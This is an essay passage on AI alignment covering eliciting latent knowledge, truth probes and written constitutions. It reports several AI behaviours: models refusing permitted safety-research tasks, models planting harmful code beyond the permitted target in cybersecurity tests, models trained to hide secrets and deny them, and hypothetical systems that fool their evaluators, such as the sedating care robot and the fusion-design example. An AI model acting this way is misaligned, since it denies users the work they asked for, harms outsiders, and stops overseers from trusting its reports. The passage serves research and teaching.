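Readable neurons may still be too numerous to follow. inneratom-ai (2026) tested 23 open models in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, a reply to Cammarata and Tigges. Within Google's Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed to keep the rise in error to 2.9 percent fell from 37.9 percent in the smallest model to 21.5 percent in the largest, but the number needed for each token rose from about 14,000 to 286,000. Another critic, testingthewaters (2026), points out in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* that how readable a network looks depends on the texts people use to examine it, while interpretability research is meant to anticipate behaviour in unfamiliar situations.

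These findings would remove one source of arbitrariness in choosing where to attach a goal, because two teams studying the same network would get the same neurons, whatever random numbers their tools start from. The findings are compatible with the theorem that predictions alone do not fix the rotation of a language model's last list of numbers. They suggest that training determines more about a network's internals than its predictions do, as Marconato and colleagues suspected.

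Researchers can also use neurons to find candidates before anyone has labelled an example. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, selected neurons that detected harmful text better than a keyword search, though usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

But a neuron that represents one clear concept may not represent the concept the designers need. In Cammarata's image networks, a smaller network had one neuron for many kinds of car where a bigger one had several. Similarly, a robot could have a neuron that responds only to "man who looks happy", which covers both the content man and the sedated one. An accuracy of 95 percent against random text doesn't rule this out, because random text rarely mentions either. Shone and Dunlap also found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons. Contentment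 is probably at least as spread out, so the designers would still need examples to work out which neurons to combine and with what weights. And the XOR circuits consisted of ordinary neurons, so labeling each neuron isn't enough to determine what a group of them computes.

### Signs that the variable is the wrong one

The designers can train several probes on different samples of notes and compare them on the sedated men and the men with stiff faces. If equally good probes agree on ordinary days but disagree about these men, that is an early warning that the examples fit more than one variable.

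If a swap doesn't change the network's forecasts, the probe has found information that the network carries but doesn't use, at least for those forecasts. If a swap changes too much, for example by also making the man more alert, the candidate is probably a mixture like the rotated variable w₁.

The variable should also relate to the rest of the model in the same way across different groups of people. The orbit network is an extreme example of failure, with a different law for each of five samples. If a candidate variable for contentment is associated with sound sleep among men who live at home but with silence among men in hospital, it may be a combination of two heuristics that each apply to only one group.

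Designers can also look at which inputs give the variable its highest values. Tigges and colleagues used AI agents to write texts that made neurons fire more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens. If the text that raises the "contentment" variable the most describes a man grinning under heavy sedation, the designers have the wrong variable, even if it worked well on ordinary notes. A robot that pursues the variable will look for such extremes, as it did with the overrated drugs.

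Mistakes in the labels are harder to catch. If a smile fooled the people who labelled the notes, it probably also fooled those who labelled the test cases. A variable that tracks what an observer would believe about the father will then score higher than one that tracks how he actually is.

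## Separating what is true from what people would believe

The hardest wrong variable for the care robot's designers to catch is the one that represents what an observer would believe about the father's health. It matches his actual health whenever somebody can check, so every example the designers can label correctly fits both. The two differ only when he is ill and nobody can tell. The robot's world model probably contains this variable, because a system that predicts what people say needs some way to predict what they believe.

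Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) made this near miss the focus of a research programme at the Alignment Research Center (ARC). *Eliciting latent knowledge* is about how to train a model to report what it has worked out about events that nobody can observe.

### The diamond in the vault

In their example, an AI guards a diamond in a vault full of sensors and machinery. It can operate the machinery in ways too complicated for people to follow. A network called the predictor takes the start of a camera recording and a planned sequence of actions, and predicts the rest of the recording. People rate the predicted videos, another model learns to imitate their ratings, and the AI carries out the actions whose video gets the best rating. A convincing fake diamond will get a high rating, like the drugged smile in the photograph.

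The predictor should have the missing information, though. It has to account for a thief's tampering with the camera in its calculations to forecast that the camera will keep showing a diamond afterward. Christiano and colleagues therefore add a second output, the reporter, which uses the predictor's internal state to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still in the room?" With an honest reporter, people could reject any plan that ends in a theft, even if they didn't understand how the plan worked.

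The obvious way to train a reporter is to use cases that people understand well enough to label, and hope that it also answers honestly in the others. Christiano and colleagues illustrate how this could fail by supposing that the predictor and the people reason with causal graphs that have different variables. The predictor might have a variable for what occupies each point in space, while people might have a single variable for the diamond's location, with values like "in the vault" and "in a robber's bag".

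Let z be everything the predictor has worked out about a case, v the predicted video and a the actions. Let T be the correct translation from the predictor's variables into human ones, and let H be the conclusion a person would draw from the video and the actions. Two possible reporters are then:

- Direct translator: T(z). It searches the points in space for the diamond and reports which human description fits that location.
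- Human simulator: H(v, a). It ignores everything in z except the video and the actions, and gives the answer a person would give.

All the labels come from people who saw the video and the actions, so every label is H(v, a). The human simulator fits them all by definition, and the direct translator fits those that are correct. Here is how each would answer when asked whether the diamond is in the vault:

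| What happens | What the video shows | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody touches the diamond | The diamond | Yes | Yes |
| A thief takes it in full view | An empty pedestal | No | No |
| A thief holds a photograph of it up to the lens, then takes it | A hand, then a photograph | No | No |
| A thief alters the camera in a way no person would notice, then takes it | The diamond | No | Yes |
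| The camera develops a fault and shows an old picture | An empty pedestal | Yes | No |

The reporters agree on the first three cases, which people can judge correctly. The other two would fool people. If the designers keep all cases like these out of the training data, both reporters get a perfect score, so nothing in the data favours the honest one.

If the labeled data includes cases that fooled people, the direct translator matches the labels less well than the human simulator does. Suppose that people label 10,000 cases and are fooled by 100 of them. The direct translator matches 9,900 labels, while the human simulator matches all 10,000.

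Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, proved general versions of both points. If the evaluator makes mistakes that a system can learn to predict, every system that always scores as well as possible on the evaluator's feedback will simulate the evaluator. If the evaluator makes no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere, a training method that does not favor any one of several equally capable systems may still produce one that simulates the evaluator. In their example, an AI learns to check computer code from an engineer's labels. Even if every label is right, the AI may have learned to predict either whether code works or what the engineer would say, and these differ when the code has bugs too subtle for the engineer to notice.

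The second theorem shows that feedback on behaviour alone cannot guarantee honesty. It does not show how likely a bad outcome is. Real training methods favour some solutions over others, and they might happen to favour honesty. The theorem also assumes that the developers and the AI share one set of variables, so ontology mismatch would be a further difficulty.

### Labels from someone who knows more

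One way to improve the labels is to have an operator tamper with the camera and then label the result. Suppose the camera has a hundred weaknesses that a person could discover. The operator exploits number 9, while an observer checks numbers 12, 17 and 90 and finds nothing wrong. A reporter that simulates the observer will get this case wrong. The care robot's designers could similarly get their label from the nurse who gave the drug instead of the daughter who saw the photograph.

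Christiano and colleagues reply that training might then produce a reporter that simulates a better observer, one who checks all hundred weaknesses. This reporter would match the operator's labels as well as an honest one would, but it would still fail if the AI exploited some fact about transistors that no person knows.

People could also use AI assistants to learn more about the world before they label anything. But training may give a predictor knowledge far more easily than anyone could explain it to people, in which case the predictor would still have knowledge that people lack. Better-informed labels would still help, because they leave fewer situations in which the two reporters give different answers.

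### Penalties on the reporter's workings

Since labels alone can't distinguish the two reporters, Christiano and colleagues looked for differences in how they work that a training penalty could exploit. They treated this as a game in which a "builder" proposes a training method and a "breaker" tries to describe a possible world where it produces a dishonest reporter. The method fails if one such world exists, however unlikely.

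A penalty on complexity favours the direct translator only if it is simpler than the human simulator. It may be simpler when the predictor is simple, because the simulator has to contain a whole model of how people reason, while the translator needs only a dictionary between two sets of variables. But the model of human reasoning has a fixed size, and the dictionary may get longer as the predictor gets more elaborate. If the predictor describes the world in terms of atoms or fields, defining "diamond" in those terms could take more space than describing how a person judges a video, and the penalty would then favour the human simulator.

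Designers could also penalize the reporter according to how much of the predictor's computation it relies on. Suppose a thief puts up a screen showing a picture of the diamond, leaves with the real one, and the screen rips a day later. The direct translator can report the theft as soon as the predictor has computed that it happens. The human simulator needs the rest of the video to determine whether people will notice the rip, so it would receive a larger penalty.

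The counterexample is a thief who first tampers with the camera so that it will show the diamond forever, then steals the diamond only if nobody can find out. Once the camera has been tampered with, the predictor has determined that people will believe the diamond is safe, but not whether it will be stolen. A reporter could save computation by answering "yes" as soon as the predictor has determined either that the diamond will be safe or that people will think so. This reporter would get a smaller penalty than an honest one, but it would answer "yes" even when the diamond is stolen.

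In early 2022 the Alignment Research Center held a contest for new ideas, which received 197 proposals and gave out $274,000, according to its *ELK prize results*. One winning idea, from Sam Marks, was to penalise reporters whose answers change sharply when the world hardly changes. Suppose a thief tries the screen trick repeatedly, raising the screen in one second, then half a second, then a quarter, until on the tenth attempt it goes up between two camera frames. The direct translator gives the same answer for the ninth and tenth attempts, but the human simulator answers that the diamond is gone in the first nine and safe in the tenth.

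To apply this penalty, designers need to measure how much the world has changed. The natural measure, the change in the predictor's internal state, can be far too small. If a predictor stored its picture of the world as a list of sentences, inserting the word "not" would barely alter its state even though the facts had changed greatly, and an honest reporter's answers would change greatly too.

All these counterexamples describe conceivable predictors, and a real one may be nothing like them. Someone who only needs a method that works on their particular network could reasonably try several of the penalties together. Christiano and colleagues thought some of the ideas, especially penalties on computation time, might still lead to progress. Christiano estimated about a 50 percent chance that a solution to the worst case exists.

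### Flint's argument that a solution would prove too much

ARC uses the term "ontology identification" for working out how a predictor's variables correspond to human ones. Alex Flint, an alignment researcher, asked what would follow if somebody had an automated method for this that was guaranteed to be safe. The method would take a predictor and a limited set of cases that people can label correctly, and produce a reporter that answers some yes-or-no question. Flint requires the reporter never to answer "yes" when the true answer is "no", and to answer "yes" in at least one case outside the set that people could label.

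If such a method existed, people could apply it repeatedly. They would add the newly answered cases to the labelled set, train a new predictor, and run the method again to get another reporter. None of these reporters ever gives a false "yes", so a combined reporter that says "yes" whenever any of them does never gives one either. If there is always another predictor with the necessary information, the process can stop only at a reporter that answers every case correctly, though Flint has no proof that it would reach one.

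A reporter like that would have to settle some strange cases. Suppose surgery turned a pet dog into its mirror image, down to the molecules. Every organ would work, but the dog would starve because its body couldn't use any food on Earth. It is unclear whether that dog would count as healthy, whereas nobody would mind if the same thing happened to a diamond. So how a concept should apply to an unfamiliar case depends on what people want from the concept. The labelled cases contained only plain facts, so it is unclear where the reporter would get information about people's values. Flint concludes that automatic identification with this guarantee is probably impossible from a limited set of easy cases, though the argument is not a proof. People could still work out a network's concepts piece by piece.

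The main reply is that a reporter can call strange cases ambiguous instead of answering them, and the AI can restrict itself to plans for which the answer is a clear "yes". In a great many cases the meaning of "the diamond is in the vault" is clear even though people can't check whether it is true, and those are the cases ARC worries about. Flint responds that a reporter also needs to know people's values to recognise where the clear cases end. Someone who had never heard that molecules can be left- or right-handed would think the mirrored dog was a clear case of a healthy dog.

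The reply seems right about the diamond, since there is little ambiguity about whether it is in a room. It is weaker for the father's health, because a new treatment might pass every test a doctor knows and still take away something the daughter would count as part of being well. Flint's argument also concerns an absolute guarantee, so it doesn't count against methods that work most of the time.

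### Looking for truth without labels

Experimenters have mostly studied a simpler question, whether a language model's activations reveal the right answer when its output is wrong. In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) tried to find that answer without human labels, which would avoid copying human mistakes. Their method, contrast-consistent search, relies on the fact that a statement and its negation can't both be true.

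For each yes-or-no question, they gave the model one text that ended in "yes" and another that ended in "no", and saved the activations for both. They subtracted the average activation of each group, so that the mere presence of the word "yes" or "no" wouldn't stand out. They then trained a probe to turn the activations into two probabilities of truth, p⁺ for the "yes" text and p⁻ for the "no" text, by minimising

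[p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + min(p⁺, p⁻)².

The first term is zero when the probabilities add up to 1. The second term penalises a probe that hedges by giving both texts 0.5. A probe that gives 0.9 and 0.2 scores 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05, while the hedging probe scores 0.25.

On average across five models and ten sets of questions, the method was right 71.2 percent of the time, compared with 67.2 percent for the models' own answers, after a correction for bias towards one answer, and 83.7 percent for a probe trained on correct labels. Burns and colleagues also put wrongly answered questions at the start of the prompt to mislead the models. This had little effect on most models, but one model's accuracy fell from 80.4 to 70.9 percent, while the probe's accuracy on it stayed above 80 percent. That was early evidence, from a single model, that a model can represent the right answer internally while giving the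 wrong one.

The formula gives a perfect score of zero to a probe for any yes-or-no property of the questions. Such a probe sets p⁺ to 1 and p⁻ to 0 when a question has the property, and does the reverse when it doesn't. "A person would answer yes" is one such property, so a probe for human belief scores as well as a probe for truth. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues proved in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (2023) that arbitrary features can satisfy the method's consistency requirement.

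They also showed that this happens in practice. A talk on the work, *Challenges With Unsupervised LLM Knowledge Discovery*, describes a test in which the model had to say whether a text was about a company or some other topic. The prompt mentioned an anti-capitalist character who always answers wrongly about companies and correctly about everything else. About half the probes learned something that matched this character's view instead of the truth. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) explains that subtracting the averages removes the most prominent difference between the two texts, but the next most prominent difference may not be truth.

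Farquhar and colleagues concluded that the method finds whatever feature is most prominent. They were more than 95 percent confident that it wouldn't directly help with alignment, and about 70 percent confident that other unsupervised methods based on consistency wouldn't either.

### Models that give wrong answers for Bob

Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, went back to using some labels. They trained 96 models to answer correctly when the name Alice appeared in the prompt and to follow a faulty rule when the name Bob appeared. In the addition task, Bob accepts a sum only if its first digit is one too high, such as 500 + 200 = 800.

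The researchers trained probes on prompts with Alice and tested them on prompts with Bob. They measured how often a probe scored a true statement above a false one, which is 0.5 for guesswork. They then calculated how much of the gap between Bob's answers and the truth the probe recovered:

(probe − floor) / (ceiling − floor).

The floor is the score of a probe trained to match Bob's answers, and the ceiling is the score of a probe trained on correct answers in Alice's prompts. The best method recovered 89 percent of the gap between them. In a harder test, the probes were trained only on the easiest quarter of Alice's questions and tested on the hardest quarter of Bob's. The best method scored 0.79, recovering 75 percent of the gap between a floor of 0.53 and a ceiling of 0.87.

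Results varied a lot between tasks. In the harder test, the best method recovered 92 percent on questions about which hemisphere a city is in but only 40 percent on science questions. Contrast-consistent search recovered 54 percent on average, but 15 percent when trained on all the questions instead of only the easy ones. The choice of layer also mattered because probes on later layers sometimes followed Bob's answers.

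Mallen and colleagues also tried an alarm that learned what the activations normally look like on Alice's easy questions and flagged anything unusual. It distinguished Bob's hard questions from Alice's with a score of about 0.95. An alarm like this can't show what is true, but in the care robot's case it might be enough to get somebody to visit the father.

These results are encouraging about models that output something other than the answer they have computed, but they are much weaker evidence about the human simulator. Bob's rules are crude, and they conflict with the truth on questions that people can answer. The researchers needed correct answers to score the probes, so a well-informed person would get even the hardest questions right. A probe for "what a well-informed person would say" would therefore have scored as well as a probe for the truth.

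### Tests from 2025 and 2026

Later experiments have made the hidden knowledge harder to extract. Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability*, trained a model to give hints about a secret word without ever stating it. They recovered the word both from the model's outputs and from its activations. Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, trained models to use a fact, such as the user's gender, while denying that they knew it. In the most effective techniques, the researchers wrote the opening words of a reply and let the model continue. This revealed the secret without any need to examine the model's internals.

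*MechELK* (2026) combines sparse autoencoders, causal tests and changes to the activations, and reports finding the hidden knowledge in 78.3 percent of cases where a model's output was wrong or evasive. Calculating such a figure requires knowing which outputs were wrong.

Two other proposals change the training instead of adding a probe. *Split Personality Training* (2026) trains a second persona inside the model to report information the model has. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) trains a model under evaluators of varying quality so that it might infer what an ideal evaluator would want. This could help if the model extrapolates from better evaluators to the truth, but it might instead extrapolate to the best possible human evaluator, the patient observer who checks all hundred weaknesses.

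The most sobering results come from Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, in *3 challenges and 2 hopes for the safety of unsupervised*, elicitation, who tested both label-free methods and methods that learn from easy labelled questions. They used data with three realistic complications:

- Some feature other than truth is prominent. When the researchers added information about whether a solution to a maths problem agreed with the user, accuracy dropped. On political claims, most methods picked up the speaker's leaning even though the prompt asked about facts.
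- One answer is much rarer than the other. Methods coped with this on maths problems but often did worse when they had to spot malicious computer commands, a task on which they were already poor.
- Some questions have no answer the model could know. Methods were often at least as confident about political opinions as about maths.

Combining several probes, or combining label-free learning with easy labels, sometimes helped, but no technique reliably did well on all three. The first complication is especially worrying for the daughter, because agreement with the user is close to the variable her robot's designers need to avoid.

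### Questions that nobody can label

Mallen and colleagues explain that they kept their hard questions within the reach of human experts because they needed correct answers to measure progress. Every experiment that scores a method against known answers has this limitation. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) finds that probes generalise reasonably well from limited labels, but names questions that people can't verify as the main challenge. Canavan and colleagues warn that a method could do well on every benchmark and then fail unnoticed in use, because nobody would have the labels to expose the failure.

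Researchers can partly distinguish a probe that tracks the truth from one that tracks people's beliefs by hiding answers from whoever builds it. For example, one team could train a probe using only what the daughter can see, and another could test it on cases where a hospital scan had revealed an illness she missed. This would catch a probe that tracks the daughter's beliefs, but not one that tracks what a doctor with a scanner would believe.

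Some hidden facts also become visible over time. Friedl and colleagues give the example of Neptune, which astronomers inferred from irregularities in the orbit of Uranus before Johann Galle saw it through a telescope in 1846. Designers could record a probe's readings on the father now and compare them with what doctors find years later. A good record would be evidence that the probe tracks his health, but only for illnesses that doctors eventually detect. If the robot later found a way to keep him looking well that no examination could ever uncover, a probe for his health and a probe for what people will ever believe about it would have had identical records until then.

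## Stating the goal in ordinary language

A daughter who hires a human nurse asks the nurse to look after her father and to be honest about how he is. She doesn't supply labelled examples or inspect the nurse's brain. Language models also take requests in ordinary language, so perhaps a sentence can serve as the pointer, without anyone having to search a network's activations for the right variable.

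### Ngo's argument and Wentworth's reply

Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, made roughly this argument in the comments under Wentworth's essay. He thought a very capable AI would probably understand what people mean by English words, and even what a wiser speaker, with more coherent concepts, would want those words to refer to. Wentworth had asked which variables in the AI's world model correspond to human ones. On Ngo's view, an English sentence identifies them, because the AI uses those variables to understand the sentence.

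Wentworth replied with the example of an AI whose training rewards it for getting him to press a button. He promises to press it if the AI designs him a fusion power generator. The AI may understand the request perfectly and still hand over a design with side effects that he won't notice until after he presses the button. Its goal is to get the button pressed, and it uses its understanding of his words only for that. So even if the right variable exists somewhere in the AI, the people who write the training signal still have to know which variable it is or have some other way to single it out.

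Ngo thought this confused pointing with motivation. He imagined four aliens. One obeys any command it understands, one learns from rewards, one would need brain surgery to acquire human values, and one would need millennia of selective breeding. A precise English sentence is a good enough pointer for the obedient alien and useless for the others. Wentworth answered that even the obedient alien needs a sentence that covers everything people care about, and that it wouldn't guess what the sentence left out.

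Another commenter doubted that the words would match in the first place. An AI's concept of a fusion generator might include only what makes fusion efficient, while a person's also includes not poisoning the neighbours. Physicists have kept the word "gravity" through several theories that explain it very differently.

After GPT-4 came out, a commenter thought that events had settled the argument. If you ask a robot that runs on a language model to pass the butter, it passes the butter on the table. It doesn't fetch butter from further away or convert the universe into computers to make sure it has succeeded. This is a fair point against anyone who expected ordinary requests to defeat AI systems, but it doesn't show how the robot would respond to "be honest" when under pressure to be dishonest.

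### Three claims about a word

People who say that a model "understands" a word may mean any of three things:

1. The model uses the word as people do.
2. The model's concept covers new cases as the human concept would.
3. The model's behaviour depends on that concept.

Suppose the care robot can define honesty, pick out the lies in a novel and explain why a white lie is still a lie, so it uses "honest" as people do. Suppose it also takes forty photographs of the father each day and sends his daughter the most cheerful one. If he smiles in one picture in ten, at random, she will see a smile on more than 98% of days. Every photograph is genuine, but most people would still call the practice misleading. The robot's ability to define honesty doesn't settle whether its concept of honesty covers this case, just as knowing what "dishonest" means didn't make the ant trap an easy case for people.

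The robot might also classify the practice as dishonest when asked, yet continue it because cheerful pictures earned good ratings in training. In that case, its concept of dishonesty is right, but its behaviour doesn't depend on that concept.

Developers can easily test word use, and current models do well at it. They can test coverage only on cases where people agree about the answer. To test whether behaviour depends on the concept, they have to watch the system act, preferably when acting on the concept requires the system to give something up.

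Learning from text also brings back the problem of the human simulator, because people mostly write "he is well" when they believe it, whether or not it is true.

### Do a model's words refer to anything?

Some philosophers doubt that a language model's words are about the world. A model trained only on text has never met a patient or held a thermometer. Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued in 2020 that a system trained only on the form of language has no connection to anything outside language, and *Beyond Hooking Onto the World* (2026) grants that their position has force.

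Mandelkern and Linzen (2023), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, reply with externalism, the view that a word's referent depends on the history of its use in a community rather than on what the speaker believes or has experienced. In their example, Luke has read one sentence about the mathematician Peano, which falsely credits him with Gödel's proof that arithmetic is incomplete. When Luke repeats the sentence, he says something false about Peano, even though his one substantial belief about Peano fits Gödel. If ants happened to trace the same sentence in the sand, they would not refer to anyone. Luke does refer to Peano because he belongs to a community whose use of the name goes back to Peano.

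Speakers also rely on experts to determine what their words refer to. Somebody who can't tell an elm from a beech still refers to beeches with "beech", and is wrong if they call an elm a beech.

The text that trains a language model has the same history behind it, so the model's words may refer to things even though it has no senses. Mandelkern and Linzen imagine a man, Izzy, who has lived since birth in a sensory deprivation chamber and communicates only through a screen. Most people would accept that he can write about Peano. Mandelkern and Linzen think the deciding question is whether a model belongs to a speech community, but they don't claim to have proved that it does. Membership may require an implicit intention to use words as the community uses them, and they leave open whether a model can have one.

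Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, answer that it can't, because meaning requires intentions. In one example, Sita says that a bat is stuck in the window, believing it to be the animal. Everyone else can see that it is a piece of sports equipment and thinks she means that. Hattiangadi and Schoubye expect most people to judge that she said something false, which would show that her intention determined what "bat" meant. Without such intentions, they argue, a model's output has no literal meaning, though people can still learn true things from it. They allow that speakers sometimes defer to someone else's meaning, as when Sita repeats an overheard remark without knowing which kind of bat it was about. But then the first speaker's intention determines the meaning, and they think such cases are rare for ambiguous words.

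This dispute affects the reports that the robot sends back more than the goal it is given. The daughter writes the instruction, and she has intentions, so "be honest with me" means something whichever side is right.

Even if externalism is right, and a word can refer to something its user is badly wrong about, reference of that kind can't guide action. Suppose someone asks Luke to put flowers on Peano's grave, and Luke believes Peano was the man who proved arithmetic incomplete. If he looks up where the man who proved it is buried, he will take the flowers to Gödel's grave. He uses the name "Peano" to refer to Peano, but he acts on his false belief about him. In the same way, "healthy" in a robot's goal could refer to health while the robot pursues whatever its world model links with the word.

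Externalism does supply a standard for correcting the robot. If its word refers to health, then a robot that counts a cheerful voice as health is wrong about health, just as a person can be wrong about beeches. A robot that treated its understanding of the word as provisional would have reason to listen to a doctor. This fits Demski's proposal that the AI use whichever models people judge to track what they care about.

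But borrowed reference depends on the community, which a machine can influence. *Technohybridism* (2026) points out that most of the philosophical debate is about whether models acquire meaning from people, and neglects how people's usage changes once they read what models write. Suppose robots write most of what families read about elderly care and regularly describe sedated patients as "content". If the word gradually came to mean "calm", a robot with the goal of keeping the father content in the community's sense would have an easier job, but he would be no better off.

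### English words for other concepts

In *AI with Alien Content and Alien Metasemantics*, Cappelen and Dever (2024) raise a different worry, that a model's words might not mean what they mean to us. When a system prints "Lucie is high risk", the output may not mean that Lucie is high risk, even though it is in English. They also describe a system that searches medical records, weather reports and traffic data to find out why people in one region are dying younger. It might find a real cause that isn't disease, violence or anything else people have a category for, and then people would have no word for it.

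They apply this to Isaac Asimov's fictional law that a robot may not injure a human being or let one come to harm. Nobody can give a system that rule if the system has no concept of injury or harm. They suggest looking for a concept in the system that is close enough to "harm", for example by checking whether what the concept applies to depends on facts about human flourishing. Alternatively, people could learn the system's concept and start using it themselves.

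For everyday words, this worry applies less to models trained on huge amounts of human writing than to a system that learned from traffic data. A model whose concept of "harm" was very different from people's would have trouble predicting what they write about it. Small differences could remain, though, especially in cases that people rarely write about.

*Asymmetric Communication* (2026) rejects the whole project because, it argues, language models have no goals that could agree or disagree with ours. It describes alignment as "constraint engineering" and warns that researchers who look for solutions inside the machine will neglect the institutions that keep its use accountable. The point about institutions is a good one, but the problem remains whether or not "goal" is the proper word. If a robot would sedate the father whenever that made him smile, his daughter still has reason to want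 its behaviour to depend on something other than his smile.

### Constitutions and specifications

AI companies already use ordinary language as a pointer on a large scale. Anthropic's constitution for Claude and OpenAI's Model Spec are long documents in plain English about how the companies' models should behave, including when instructions conflict. They are compressed pointers in Demski's sense, since a request for honesty relies on the network having learned the concept of honesty from the rest of its training data.

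Such a text can influence a model's behaviour in several ways. The simplest is to include it at the start of every conversation. Another is to use it for grading. In a method that Anthropic published in 2022, a model criticises and rewrites its own answers using written principles. A model then judges which of two answers fits the principles better, and training makes answers like the preferred one more likely. In this second stage, the principles affect training through the judge's choices, so the trained model could learn to satisfy the judge's interpretation of "honest" rather than to be honest, much as the care robot could learn to satisfy the daughter.

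A developer can also train the network on descriptions of the assistant. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) describes an experiment in which researchers trained a model on many rewordings of the statement that an AI assistant named Pangolin answers in German. The training included no examples of Pangolin's answers. When the researchers then told the model to respond as Pangolin, it wrote in German.

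### Selecting a character the network already knows

Marks and colleagues at Anthropic explain such results with what they call the persona selection model. To predict text, a network has to predict what all sorts of people and fictional characters would say next, so it learns to simulate many characters, or personas. Later training picks out and refines one of them, the Assistant. On this account, each training example serves in effect as evidence about what sort of character would give that answer.

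An invented calculation shows why a few examples might be enough. Suppose the network has learned three kinds of carer from its reading:

- The soother usually keeps bad news from the family.
- The candid carer nearly always passes it on.
- The careful carer passes it on only if the family could find out anyway.

Suppose the soother starts with a probability of 90 percent, and the candid and careful carers with 5 percent each. The designers train on cases they can check, where the candid and careful carers both report bad news 90 percent of the time and the soother 30 percent. After five examples of a carer reporting bad news, the soother's probability falls below 4 percent. A network that had to learn candour from scratch could hardly do so from five examples.

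But the candid and careful carers are now at 48 percent each, and a million more examples of the same kind would leave them equal. The human simulator poses the same problem, except that it is a reporter rather than a character.

The designers can't show the robot a correctly labelled example of a case that nobody could ever check, but they can write that the carer tells the family even when the family could never find out. That description fits only one of the three characters. The Pangolin experiment gives some hope that a description alone can change behaviour. Confirming that this description had worked would be much harder than confirming that Pangolin writes in German, because nobody can label the cases it covers.

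The examples also have to agree with the text. Suppose a developer wants a model to keep its standing instructions confidential. The developer could train it to reply either that it has no instructions or that it can't discuss them, and both would work. But Marks and colleagues predict that training on the false reply would select a character more willing to lie, whatever the constitution says about honesty.

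#### Evidence for the model, and its limits

Marks and colleagues cite several kinds of evidence. Training a model on one narrow bad habit, such as writing insecure code, can change its character much more broadly. Internal features for sarcasm or flattery are active when a network reads about sarcastic or flattering people, and when researchers strengthen these features in the Assistant, it behaves the same way. One direction in activation space separates the Assistant from other characters. It exists before a network has any training as an assistant, and at that stage it seems to represent helpful, professional people.

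The phrase "AI assistant" also carries unwanted associations. When someone began Claude Opus 4's private reasoning with words about hiding a secret goal, the model continued that the goal was making paperclips. That is a stock example from writing about AI takeover, and Marks and colleagues find it extremely implausible that anything in Claude's later training encouraged it. Much of what people have written about AI concerns machines like HAL 9000 and the Terminator, so a network told that its character is an AI may predict that the character will behave badly. Marks and colleagues cite work from 2026 in which adding descriptions of well-behaved AI to the early training data made the finished assistant behave better, and adding descriptions of badly behaved AI made it behave worse.

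For some traits, there is hardly any existing character for training to select. Few characters in books are comfortable with being switched off, have no lasting memory or have to coordinate with many copies of themselves. Marks and colleagues see Claude's constitution partly as an attempt to create such a character for later training to draw out. On this view, the document supplies the character as well as pointing to it.

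They aren't sure how much of an assistant's behaviour the model explains. At one extreme, the network only simulates, and everything that resembles wanting belongs to the character. At the other, the network has aims of its own and plays the Assistant to further them. In that second case, a constitution could describe the character exactly without changing the network's aims.

### Where human writing has no example

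A phrase that selects a character works best if the network can predict what that character would do in the case at hand. In March 2026 *I'm Bearish On Personas For ASI Safety* argued that this will fail for superintelligence, even if the persona selection model is roughly right. No text in the training data comes from a kind and superintelligent being, so a network that grows far beyond human ability has to extrapolate. The post illustrates the gap with nonsense words, asking what a virtuous character of 2026 would think about "plorking" humanity's "greenge". People who became much wiser in a way they endorsed would presumably work out an answer. A network that grew by solving endless maths and programming problems might also reach one, but according to the post, there is no reason to expect the two answers to agree. In the comments, its author compares this to firing a paintball at a wall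 in the dark and having a friend later shoot an arrow at the same wall, where it will most likely miss the paint.

One commenter pointed out that people who grew into superintelligences wouldn't have an example to follow either. This undermines the comparison without refuting the argument, since the post compares a specific way of training AI with an unspecified, ideal way for humans to grow up. Among actual proposals for making people smarter, selecting embryos seems fairly safe but can only raise intelligence so far, and altering adult brains might distort people's values as badly as training distorts a network's.

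Another commenter expected a model that became superintelligent to keep the motives and habits that training had strengthened, rather than guess how a superintelligence behaves. The same commenter saw a danger in characters who only display virtue, since they might stop once they had the power to, but such a character would have been misaligned from the start.

This seems right about goals turning random at some threshold, but it doesn't solve the problem of new cases. A robot can stay honest throughout training and still face a situation that its concept of honesty doesn't settle.

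A more practical reply is to avoid superintelligent characters. Developers could aim for AI safety researchers of about human ability, a kind of person human writing often describes, and have them work on the rest of the problem. Some commenters hoped that such models would also notice the lack of a plan and refuse to build anything more dangerous. The post's author expects that developers would retrain a model that refused to work for them.

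One commenter thought the original argument had missed its best point, which is that the benevolent character is fictional, so there is no fact about what it is like in cases its inventors never considered. The closest thing to such a fact is the developers' idea of the character, and a much more intelligent system will think of many questions that this idea doesn't answer. As with the mirrored dog, somebody has to decide how to extend the concept.

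A goal stated in ordinary language can at least specify who decides unsettled cases. "If you aren't sure that we would call this honest, ask us" describes familiar conduct, since human writing has many examples of people checking before they act. The instruction works only if the system notices that it has reached an unsettled case and can explain it to people who may not have the concepts for it.

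### Whether behaviour follows the words

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government research body, has tested whether models do what the text asks. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues used four leading models as coding assistants inside a simulated AI company and looked for sabotage of safety research. They confirmed no sabotage, though two Claude models often refused the safety research tasks. Refusal is much less worrying than sabotage because it is open, but the models still declined work that their users wanted done.

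Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, measured something closer to whether models obey a written limit. They built 100 simulated cybersecurity exercises, each with instructions that named the permitted target, and counted how often a model tried to plant harmful code in an outsider's software. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 did so in 60 percent of runs, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in 32 percent, Claude Opus 4.8 in 8 percent, GPT-5.6 Sol in 7 percent, Claude Opus 5 in 1 percent and Claude Mythos 5.1 in 0.3 percent. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5 never did.

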